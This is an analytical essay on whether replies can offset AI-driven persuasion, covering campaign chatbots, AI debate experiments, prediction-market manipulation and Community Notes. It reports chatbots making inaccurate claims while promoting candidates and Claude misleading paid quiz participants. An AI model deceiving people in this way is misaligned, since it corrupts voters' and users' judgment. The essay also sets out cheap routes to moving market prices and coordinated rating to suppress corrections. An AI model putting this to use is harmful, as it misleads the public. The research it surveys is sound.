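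Other people stick with the first message. Chong and Druckman found that people who formed a considered opinion as they took in the first message tended to keep it when they heard the other side. Their *Counter-Framing Effects* adds that people motivated to form strong opinions tend to defend them against later replies. Chatbots might produce more of these opinions than advertisements do, since a conversation takes more thought. If so, the other side would have to reply early to people who had talked to the campaign's chatbot, and late to people who had only half-listened to its advertisements.

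Political questions to Claude were roughly ten times as common on Election Day 2026 as in late September. Many of these conversations may therefore happen when opponents have almost no chance to respond before people vote.

### What an advertising lead is worth

American television advertising shows what happens when one side in a real contest says more than the other. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. In one of their two methods, they compared neighboring counties in the same state but different television markets. Voters in these counties tend to be similar but may see very different numbers of advertisements.

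The table shows how much a candidate's share of the two-party vote rose for every 100 advertisements the candidate ran beyond the opponent's total in the last two months. It also shows how many advertisements each party ran in the average county.

| Office | Gain from a lead of 100 ads (percentage points) | Democratic ads | Republican ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 1,579 | 1,171 |
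| Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1,758 | 1,637 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1,779 | 1,788 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 | 449 | 375 |
| Attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 305 | 296 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 88 | 79 |

In most of these contests the two sides ran almost the same number of advertisements on average, so their effects mostly cancelled out. Running no advertisements could still have lost a side the election. If Democrats had run none in the average race for governor, the Republicans' 1,788 would have gained them between 1 and 1.6 percentage points, enough to decide a close race, assuming every advertisement has the same effect.

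Advertisements had more effect in contests that voters knew less about. Sides and colleagues found little sign that the ads worked by changing which party's supporters turned out, and concluded that they mainly persuaded people who were going to vote anyway. They put the cost of an extra vote at about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. A $2 million advertising lead in a Senate race would therefore be worth about 10,000 votes.

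These results support the optimists in one respect, since rival campaigns tend to match each other's advertising. But the campaigns do this because each party can raise a lot of money and see what the other is broadcasting.

### When the two sides reach different people

Two campaigns can offset each other on average even if few people hear both. Suppose a campaign and a reply each reach 40 percent of the population and move the people they reach by 5 points, in opposite directions. If hearing one doesn't affect the chance of hearing the other, 16 percent of the population (0.4 × 0.4) hear both. The table compares this with a reply that reaches only 10 percent.

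| What people hear | Reply reaches 40% | Reply reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 16% | 4% |
| Only the campaign | 24% | 36% |
| Only the reply | 24% | 6% |
| Neither | 36% | 54% |
| Average shift toward the campaign | 0 points | 1.5 points |

When the campaign and the reply have equal reach, average opinion doesn't move, but 48 percent of the population has heard only one side and moved 5 points toward it. Those movements may not cancel when people vote. If the campaign mostly reaches undecided voters while the reply mostly reaches people who already opposed the campaign, the campaign gains votes even though average opinion stays the same. With the smaller reply, the average shift is 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 points, three-quarters of the shift without a reply.

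This calculation assumes that the reply makes its own case, which can persuade people who never heard the campaign. A rebuttal of a claim is useful only to people who have heard the claim. If the reply were purely a rebuttal, it would affect only the 16 percent who heard both sides, and the average would still shift by 0.4 × 5 − 0.16 × 5 = 1.2 points, even though both sides reached the same number of people. If the rebuttal reached 10 percent of people instead of 40, the shift would be 1.8 points.

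### Answering a message nobody else can see

To aim a rebuttal well, opponents need to know what the campaign has said and to whom. They can't easily find out when a chatbot like the one Velez and colleagues built argues covertly with each user.

Personalization makes the problem worse. Suppose the campaign's chatbot divides its audience equally among ten arguments, and the opponents discover one of them and rebut it. If each side reaches 40 percent of the population, only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.6 percent of people hear both that argument and its rebuttal. The rebuttal lowers the population average by 0.08 points, while the campaign raised it by 2. The opponents could rebut all ten arguments, but each person would then hear nine rebuttals of claims they had never come across.

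The opponents' best option may be to make their own case instead of trying to rebut the campaign's. They could also offer a chatbot that asks people what they have heard and responds to it. This chatbot would have as much information about each person's doubts as the campaign's chatbot does, but people would have to choose to use it, and those the campaign had convinced would have little reason to.

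Human volunteers couldn't easily counter a campaign that uses AI. In typed conversations, even elite debaters were less persuasive than AI unless Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down. The opposing side may therefore need to use AI too.

### Two AIs arguing before the same person

Most experiments on AI persuasion can't show what happens when both sides have AI, because each participant hears from only one side. For instance, AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes the experiments on the American, Canadian and Polish elections, in which researchers assigned each voter to a chatbot that promoted one side or the other.

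The closest evidence comes from research on AI debate, which AI safety researchers have proposed as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person judges which is right. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can expose it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never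 existed.

After reading a debate, people chose the true statement 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent. Among people who heard a single AI argue for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. People in the debate group started out less accurate than a coin flip, so they would have improved even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. Their final accuracy was less than 8 points above guessing. The 507 participants were also split among five versions of the experiment, with only about 100 people in each. When another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject, 58.4 percent were right, which wasn't reliably better than chance.

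A single AI produced no gain partly because of how the experiment was designed. The AI argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so its good and bad influence could cancel out in the average even if it was very persuasive.

An earlier experiment shows how much such an average can conceal. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants were skeptical of the scientific consensus. They could all question the AIs, which had sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent when two AIs argued opposing sides, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single AI that was right about half the time.

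Their detailed figures make it possible to separate the sessions in which the lone AI was right from those in which it was wrong:

| Who argued | Sessions that ended with the right answer |
|---|---|
| One AI, arguing for the truth | 84% |
| Two AIs, on opposite sides | 70% |
| One AI, arguing for the falsehood | 37% |

People did better with a debate than with a misleading adviser, but worse than with an honest one. On these numbers, a debate is better unless the lone adviser is right more than about 70 percent of the time. Someone who doesn't know whether to trust a campaign should therefore want to hear its opponents, even though people do worse after hearing an opponent when the campaign is telling the truth.

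Debate helped mostly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Among people who were confident and correct at the start, 13 percent abandoned their answer after a debate, compared with 27 percent after talking to one AI. Among those who were confident and wrong, 33 percent corrected their answer after a debate and 42 percent after talking to one AI, though that difference could be chance. Hearing both sides may do little to correct a mistaken belief that a population already holds.

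These are favorable conditions for a reply. Both sides had equally capable AI and equal space, the questions had correct answers, and the audience heard both sides together and was trying to work out which was right. A voter who hears one side in a private chat and reads the other in a leaflet two weeks later has a much harder time comparing them.

### Whether groups judge a debate better

Carro and colleagues also looked at groups, which matters more for collective judgment. When they combined participants' answers by majority vote, the share of groups that were right rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When they gave more weight to confident people, the share rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

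Voting added little accuracy after the debate. Individuals in the pooled data were then right 61.3 percent of the time, only about one percentage point less often than the majorities. The groups improved so much partly because they had started so low. Under Condorcet's theorem, a debate that raises individual accuracy from below 50 percent to above it improves a group's accuracy more than any one member's.

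Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent when people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. One possible reason is that the debate had already covered the main arguments, so people had little new information to give each other. When each person deliberated with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, but the increase could be due to chance.

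People might also ask an AI to judge the arguments for them, but Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, although chance could explain the fall.

### AI-written counterspeech

AI could also help opponents reply in public. Most research on this concerns counterspeech, which means answering hateful or abusive posts instead of deleting them. Human volunteers find this work distressing and risk retaliation, and there are far more posts than they can answer. AI removes those limits, but its replies may not work.

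Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments from political communities on Reddit. Human raters found replies based on the preceding conversation and the user's past comments more persuasive than generic ones. Several other ways of tailoring the replies made them worse. The raters were observers, so their scores can't show whether the replies would change the minds of people who write such comments.

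In a field experiment that Cima and colleagues describe, Bär and colleagues found that AI replies tailored to hateful posts could increase toxic behavior, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting. Stopping abuse is a different task from answering a political argument, but a campaign's opponents face the same risk of provoking the people they want to persuade. They would have to test their replies on the intended audience before sending millions of them.

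### Contests without equal sides

Even when two campaigns offset each other perfectly, the public may be no closer to the truth. If one campaign accurately warns that a bridge is unsafe and another persuades people equally well that it is sound, average opinion doesn't change and people keep driving across the bridge. People may also come away with false beliefs that don't show up in their overall opinion. In the election experiments, according to David Rand in Scientific American, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made far more inaccurate claims than those promoting their opponents, in every country and with every AI model tested.

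Two sides using the same AI may not offset each other. In the American election experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters only 1.5 points toward Trump. If the electorate were evenly divided and every voter talked to the chatbot for the other candidate, average opinion would shift (3.9 − 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1.2 points toward Harris.

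When AI makes persuasion cheaper for both sides, the side with more money can gain a larger lead. Suppose one side has $6 million, the other has $1.5 million, and persuading a voter costs $100. The richer side wins over 60,000 people and the poorer side 15,000, a difference of 45,000. If AI halves the cost for both, they win over 120,000 and 30,000, and the difference grows to 90,000, unless the richer side runs out of people it can persuade.

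Some campaigns face no organized opponent. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. A tax break worth $50 million to one company might cost each of five million residents $10. The company has a strong incentive to run a chatbot campaign for it, but few residents would spend a weekend arguing against it.

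Such campaigns may also have the most persuadable audiences. Voters know little about minor offices, and few advertisements inform them. The largest lead that Sides and colleagues recorded in a race for state treasurer was 1,000 advertisements. They estimate that a lead of this size would gain a candidate about 3.4 percentage points in that race, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 points in a presidential race.

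## Prediction markets, where correcting an error pays

A one-sided campaign often meets no organized opposition because nobody has enough to gain from answering it. A prediction market, where people bet on future events, pays anyone who corrects a wrong price. Historical attempts to manipulate prices mostly failed within hours or days. But in the largest experiment so far, more than half the effect of a small push remained two months later.

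### A false price as an offer of profit

In a typical prediction market, a "yes" share pays one unit of money if an event happens, and a "no" share pays the same if it doesn't. If a "yes" share costs 0.62, traders as a group seem to put the chance at about 62 percent.

Some markets use an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe a common version, which holds a reserve of both kinds of share and sets the price from them:

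**price of yes = no shares ÷ (yes shares + no shares)**

When someone buys yes shares, the program turns each unit of money spent into one yes share and one no share. It keeps the no shares and gives the buyer enough yes shares to leave the product of its two reserves unchanged. Suppose it starts with 100 of each, so the product is 10,000, and a manipulator wants to raise the price of yes to 55 percent.

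| | Yes shares in reserve | No shares in reserve | Price of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After the manipulator spends 10.55 on yes | 90.45 | 110.55 | 55% |
| After another trader spends 9.55 on no | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The manipulator receives 20.1 yes shares. If the true chance is 50 percent, they are worth 10.05 on average, half a unit less than they cost. The trader who still believes in 50 percent undoes the push by buying 20.1 no shares for 9.55, and gains on average the half unit that the manipulator loses.

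Real traders may not go that far, because they would risk 9.55 units for an average gain of 0.5. Suppose a trader has 100 units and is cautious enough that losing half of them would hurt as much as doubling them would help. This trader would spend only about 4.65 units, lowering the price to 52.5 percent. A second trader with the same money and beliefs would lower it to about 51.3 percent. Correction therefore depends on how many people are watching the market and how much money they have.

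### When traders take the price as news

Correction also fails if traders change their minds when the price moves. Suppose the trader who put the probability at 50 percent gives the new price of 55 a weight of 0.4. The trader's new belief is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 50 = 52 percent, so the trader no longer expects to profit from pushing the price below 52. If all traders gave the price full weight, nobody would bet against it and it would stay at 55.

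This can be reasonable, because a large purchase may come from someone who knows something, and other traders usually can't tell that person from a manipulator. People who copied planted votes on websites made a similar mistake.

Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. After a push from 50 to 55, the price moved only about 40 percent of the way back, even though the traders ignored the price when forming their beliefs. The price recovered more fully when there were more traders or when they agreed more beforehand, and less fully when they learned from the price.

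### Earlier attempts to move prices

The older evidence mostly supports the view that markets correct manipulation. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. The odds moved visibly, but other bettors' reactions roughly offset one another. In a 2006 study by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, some traders in laboratory markets earned extra money if prices were high. The other traders knew they would try to push prices up and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

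Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied attacks on real election markets. On October 15, 2004, a single trader's sales cut the price of George W. Bush's re-election on the TradeSports website from 54 to 10 in three minutes. The effect was undetectable within minutes of the attack ending. An earlier 13-point drop took about 45 minutes to disappear. In New York's betting markets between 1880 and 1944, where party operatives bet openly and newspapers often accused them of manipulation, prices returned nearly to their old level within days. Rhode and Strumpf also made random trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, and prices typically recovered within a few hours.

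These attacks may have been unusually easy to correct. Traders can more easily recognize a 44-point crash with no news behind it as a mistake than a 5-point rise, which could easily be real. In the historical cases, nobody knows where the price would have gone without the attack. The Iowa experiment avoids that problem, but it consisted of only 15 bets on two related markets, so it could have missed a small lasting effect.

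Manipulators in laboratory markets have done better when they didn't mind losing money. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) gave manipulators plenty of cash, told them the right answer, and paid them only for misleading forecasters who were watching the market. Prices stopped being informative, so the forecasters did worse. The researchers deliberately favored the manipulators and ran only one session of each version, so the result shows that manipulation can work, not that it usually does. Like these manipulators, though, a political campaign cares more about the public's impression than about its trading losses.

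Manipulation can also do harm by making people distrust accurate prices. In Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, laboratory prices indicated the truth in over 90 percent of markets without manipulators. With manipulators, the figure was 75 percent when everyone knew about them and 68 percent when people knew only that there might be some. After watching the prices, participants playing managers voted on a policy. When they suspected manipulation but there was none, they lost 37 percent of what they could have gained because they were reluctant to follow the market.

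### Pushing 817 markets at random

Rasooly and Rozzi ran their main experiment on Manifold, a website where about 10,000 active users bet on topics such as politics, wars, technology and sports. Users bet with a play currency convertible into charitable donations, and the site ranked them by their earnings. Manifold's prices were good forecasts. For example, events priced near 40 percent happened about 40 percent of the time.

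From December 2023 to April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in one group until the price rose 5 points, bought "no" shares in another until it fell 5 points, and left the third alone. This made the average price 10 points higher in the first group than in the second. They then left the markets to recover.

| Time since the bet | Gap between markets pushed up and down | Share of the push reversed |
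|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Most of the first month's correction came in the first week. After 60 days, 46 of the markets had closed with a known result, which no earlier bet could influence. Among the markets still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

Markets with more traders corrected faster. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33 percent of the push disappeared within a week, compared with 17 percent in the rest. For questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, the figure was 47 percent, compared with 23 percent for other questions. Traders who can look up an outside estimate have less reason to trust the market's price. The Metaculus difference could be chance, though, and the researchers didn't assign questions to Metaculus at random. Even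 in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37 percent of the push had disappeared after a week.

The reward for correcting these prices was tiny. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money, or $2, to move. In a market that started at 50 percent, reversing a $2 push would have earned a trader about 10 cents for charity, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example. Many users may have noticed an odd price and decided that correcting it wasn't worth their time.

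Real money didn't clearly make markets better at correcting errors. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, spending an average of about $16 to move each price 4 points. The 8-point gap shrank considerably over six days but did not close. Prices appeared to correct faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also busier, and the two experiments gave similar results among markets with some trading in the previous day.

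Larger markets may or may not correct errors better. They attract more traders with more money, but a price push of the same size costs more to reverse and may look more like an informed trader's. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Keeping up the pressure

Rasooly and Rozzi pushed each price only once, and they think a determined manipulator who kept betting could do more. But in a market, repeating the push costs money. If traders fully reversed the push in the example every day, a manipulator who renewed it daily for a year would have to stake more than 3,800 units and would lose about 184 on average. If traders reversed only part of each push, keeping the price high would be cheaper.

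These losses can even make the market more accurate. In the model in Hanson and Oprea (2009), *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, other traders adjust for the direction they expect the manipulator to push the price. They don't know the manipulator's exact target, and this uncertainty makes good information more profitable, so more traders seek it out. The theory relies on traders being able to respond to that incentive, and users of a small market may not bother.

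Simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a rich trader with a biased view can shift a price only temporarily. The shift is larger when that trader has more of the market's money, and it lasts longer when others follow the price or are slow to change their minds. The paper mentions a French trader who temporarily raised Donald Trump's odds in 2024 by betting $45 million on him. The bet paid off when Trump won. Outside observers can't tell from such a bet whether the trader is manipulating the market or knows better than everyone else.

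Traders can also profit by influencing the outcome they bet on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied bets on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. It found signs that some traders bought or sold Bitcoin in the last ten seconds to make their bets win, and identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million this way over two months, mostly from small investors. The pattern largely disappeared once the website paid out on an average price over the last minute. Election markets don't have this weakness because nobody can change a vote count by trading. A market on what is trending on social media might have it, because planted accounts could help decide the result.

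### When the news quotes a false price

A manipulated price can influence the public even if traders soon correct it. The 2004 attack on Bush's odds cost about $20,000 and received wide press coverage. *The Wall Street Journal* was one of the papers that reported the attack, and a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000.

News outlets now quote market odds much more often. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, has an agreement with the prediction market Polymarket, and rival markets have similar agreements with CNN, CNBC and Fox. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, matched 173.7 million trades to news articles from 2024 and 2025. They found almost 45,000 price jumps of at least 5 points during unusually one-sided trading.

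Articles quoted a market's odds about a third more often after a jump than in ordinary weeks for the same market. The jumps may not have caused the extra coverage, because a candidate's bad debate could both move the price and give journalists a reason to write. Earlier trading volume was a much better predictor than the size of the jump of how often articles quoted a market's odds.

Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated how much trading normally accompanies a 5-point move and divided that amount by the chance that news outlets quote the market within a week.

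| Markets | Trading behind a 5-point move | Chance of being quoted | Trading per quoted move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | about $940,000 |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | about $820,000 |

Obscure markets are cheap to move, but journalists rarely look at them, so they offer little advantage to a manipulator who wants publicity. In a prominent market, about one price jump in 14 led to a quotation in the press.

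The real cost would be much lower than these totals because a manipulator could later sell the shares. If the manipulator lost 5 percent of the stake, roughly as in the earlier example, a quoted move in a prominent market would cost about $41,000, which a national campaign could easily afford. However, Ibrahim and Zaki didn't test whether quoted odds change what readers believe or how they vote.

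The article also stays online after the price recovers. Traders can profit from correcting the price, but not from correcting what the article's readers believe.

### AI traders as correctors

AI could make it worthwhile to correct errors in markets too small to interest people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems are now probably about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. AI systems can also make far more forecasts than people can.

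Suppose an AI forecast costs 1 cent and correcting a mispriced market earns 10 cents. If one market in five is mispriced, the AI spends 5 cents on average to find each one and makes a profit. If only one in twenty is mispriced, it spends 20 cents and loses money. Cheaper forecasts would make it profitable to check markets even where errors are rare.

But even an AI as good as an expert has to be more accurate than the current price to make money, and it has to form its own estimate. An AI that uses the market price as evidence could copy a manipulator's error, as human traders do. Automated programs already did much of the trading on Manifold during the experiment, yet the pushes lasted for weeks. Today's forecasters might do better than those older programs, but nobody has repeated the experiment.

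Many AI traders may also make the same mistake. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a small AI model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies were all right or all wrong more often than independent traders would have been. Using different models may not prevent this, since *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that separate AI models making live trading calls shared a tendency to expect prices to rise.

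Agreement is useful when the shared information is accurate. In a simulation from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as AI traders replaced people who traded at random. But in *Machine Spirits* (2026), some AI models created price bubbles by settling on the same wrong strategy.

Adding many similar traders may do little to make a crowd's average more accurate. If the errors of 1,000 AI traders have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as accurate as that of two independent traders. Anyone who notices the shared error can profit by betting against it, and the AI traders' losses leave them with less money to bet next time. But this takes time, and the people who disagree need enough money to move the price. If most of the money is bet on one model's forecasts, the price could stay wrong until the outcome is known.

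If many AI traders search the same websites, a manipulator could also plant a false report there that increases all their forecasts and leads them to buy. That would raise the price without the manipulator having to pay for shares.

Human traders can also be persuaded, even with money at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that comments on a market's page might move its price, and AI can write persuasive comments in any quantity. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude misled some people who were paid for correct answers. Traders are probably harder to fool, because they have more time to check and can look at other sources.

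### Why voters don't have the same incentive

A trader who knows that an event has a 50 percent chance when "Yes" shares trade at 55 cents can spend $1,000 on "No" shares at 45 cents each. If the purchase doesn't move the price, the average profit is about $111, which could pay for a few hours of research.

Voters gain almost nothing by being right, as the economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose a million people vote, and either side's share is equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 percent. One more vote then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result. If the better outcome is worth $5,000 to a voter, choosing correctly is worth 5 cents on average. Ten minutes of a voter's time is worth more than that, so many people sensibly don't read about the issue. Bryan Caplan goes further and argues that mistaken political beliefs do individual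 voters so little harm that people can keep the ones they enjoy.

Voters who care about other people have a much stronger reason to be careful. If the better outcome is worth $100 to each of a million residents, a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing it about is worth $1,000 to the population. Many people follow politics out of duty or interest, but they get little feedback because nobody can show them what would have happened if the other side had won, whereas traders learn whether their prediction was right when the market pays out.

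A trader who sees a large error can also bet more money on correcting it, and successful traders have more to bet next time. A voter who realizes that a campaign has misled 50,000 people still has one vote, and can do more only by persuading others.

Election betting doesn't correct voters' false beliefs, because traders earn money by predicting how people will vote, even if people are voting on false information. If an AI campaign is successfully misleading voters, well-informed traders will raise the odds of the side it supports. A market in the consequences of a decision, such as whether a town will flood if it builds a barrier, could give voters more useful information, but they would still need a reason to look at it.

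## How platforms organize correction through Community Notes and Wikipedia

Many people correct other people's false beliefs without pay, even though voters gain little by correcting their own. Wikipedia's volunteers undo bad edits to its articles. On X, nearly a million users had written or rated Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts, by the end of 2024. Once a note appears, people repost the misleading post about half as often as they otherwise would. But only about one in eleven proposed notes appears, usually after the post has done most of its spreading.

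### How a note gets published

Users who join Community Notes can write a short note explaining why a post is misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public can't see the note until it has passed this rating stage.

A majority isn't enough to publish a note. People who have usually disagreed in their past ratings must both find it helpful, an approach called bridging. To identify these people, X fits a model to the ratings that about 1.5 million contributors have given to about 3 million notes. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the program's original name, published the model:

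**predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n**

Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". The first term, μ, is how favorably contributors rate notes in general, i_u is how much more generous a particular rater is than average, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness score. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n. It raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

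*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the model infers viewpoints from whatever best accounts for the differences in how people vote. It isn't given labels for who is on the left or the right.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current rule for displaying a note. The note needs an i_n of at least 0.40, the same threshold as in 2022, and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass several other checks, and its status can change for two weeks before it locks.

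### Why approval from one side is not enough

Suppose a post claims that a city hospital has closed its emergency department. Note A says that the poster always lies to embarrass the government. Note B says that the department has moved to a new entrance, and links to the hospital's announcement. Two camps of raters, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, rate both notes. Assume that μ is 0.2 and that all raters are equally generous, so i_u is 0.

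| | Average rating, first camp | Average rating, second camp | i_n | f_n | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| Note A, if opinion divides further | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | Yes |

For note A, the model has to satisfy 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.9 for the first camp and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.1 for the second, which gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.4. If the first camp becomes more enthusiastic and the second becomes more hostile by the same amount, f_n rises and i_n stays the same.

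Extra supporters don't help note A either. If 900 of its 1,000 raters came from the first camp, its simple average would be 0.82, higher than note B's 0.80. The model would still score it 0.3, because it attributes the first camp's support to a shared viewpoint. This protects readers from a one-sided crowd, but it also lets a large enough group on either side block a note.

### Notes that never appear

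The calculation above leaves out a penalty that keeps notes with few ratings from appearing too soon. Laprevotte shows that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that pull its score toward zero. With the penalty, Note B would need 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note that would eventually settle at 0.45 would need 72.

Many good notes never get enough ratings to be published. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every check except the helpfulness threshold. A third were rated well enough but by too few people. Among the older notes in that third, 69 percent received no further ratings from eligible contributors after the first three days, so waiting longer would not have helped.

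X displays about 9 percent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share fell from a peak of 13.1 percent in March 2024 to 8.2 percent in May 2025. It also cites an analysis in which 74 percent of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it.

The notes that do appear seem reliable. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the program for X's owner, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 97 percent of the notes in a study of COVID-19 and vaccine notes were entirely accurate. The system therefore publishes few false corrections, but it leaves many misleading posts uncorrected.

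Changing the publication rule could reduce that drawback. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on every measure, as those of several notes that X has already published. Tested on 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published about 36,000 more, and recruited raters found these about as helpful as the notes that qualified only under X's rule. But notes that qualified under both rules would have appeared only about an hour earlier.

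### How much a note slows a post

Displaying a note on a post reduced its later reposts by 62 percent on average, according to *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 English-language posts on which contributors had written notes. They matched each post that displayed a note with a similar post that didn't, and compared how reposting changed once the note appeared. The reduction grew from 39 percent in the first hour to 68 percent in the twelfth. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post.

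Miller and colleagues cite a similar result from Slaughter and colleagues, who found a 46 percent drop in reposts after a note appeared. Neither study could assign notes at random, and a post that attracts a note may also be attracting criticism elsewhere, which could account for some of the drop. In the study by Chuai and colleagues, however, the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

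The effect on a post's total spread is much smaller, because much of the sharing happens before a note appears. Half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours came within about six hours, when only 13.5 percent of the eventual notes had appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced total reposts over the 36 hours by 15 percent, and that the reduction would have been 53 percent if every note had appeared two hours after the post. Slaughter and colleagues found a reduction of about 12 percent over a post's lifetime.

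An effect this size could easily go undetected in platform-wide data. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) compared posts from before and after notes became visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022, and in the rest of the world two months later. They found no evidence that the roll-out reduced reposts or likes of misleading posts.

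Suppose a campaign's misleading posts would receive a million reposts without notes, and a tenth of these belong to posts that eventually display a note. If each of those posts loses 15 percent of its reposts, the campaign loses 15,000 reposts, or 1.5 percent of the total. These figures also measure only sharing. Someone who saw a post before its note appeared may never learn that it was misleading.

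### When a minority of raters acts together

Truong and colleagues tested how well X's published program withstands raters who deliberately mark helpful notes as unhelpful. They simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, so they knew which notes were helpful. Even when every rater was honest, the program failed to publish more than 40 percent of the helpful notes. That share rose above 80 percent when some raters were much more generous than others, and it also rose when people mostly rated notes from their own side. In a smaller simulation where every rater rated every note, the program missed only about 1 percent of the helpful notes.

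Deliberate sabotage made the results far worse. The program normally ignores raters who often disagree with the final decisions. But once about 12 percent of raters consistently voted down helpful notes, they shifted those decisions enough to avoid being ignored, and no helpful notes appeared. Groups of 5 to 20 percent of raters could also suppress notes on one side of an issue.

X's actual system may be harder to manipulate than the basic model. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) notes that X adds safeguards, such as detecting groups of people who rate together and collecting more ratings before finalizing a note's status. A campaign would also need enough accounts in the program, although AI makes planted accounts cheaper to run.

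People have already tried to suppress notes in this way. Columbia Journalism Review describes a conspiracy channel on Telegram that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached helpful status within about three hours but lost it about a day later. We can't tell how many subscribers took part or whether their ratings caused the change. Researchers found at least 20 other similar appeals.

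### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed developers to connect AI systems that write notes, though human contributors still do all the rating. A new system has to pass automated checks on 50 notes, such as whether nearly all the links work. Its daily quota then depends on its success rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500.

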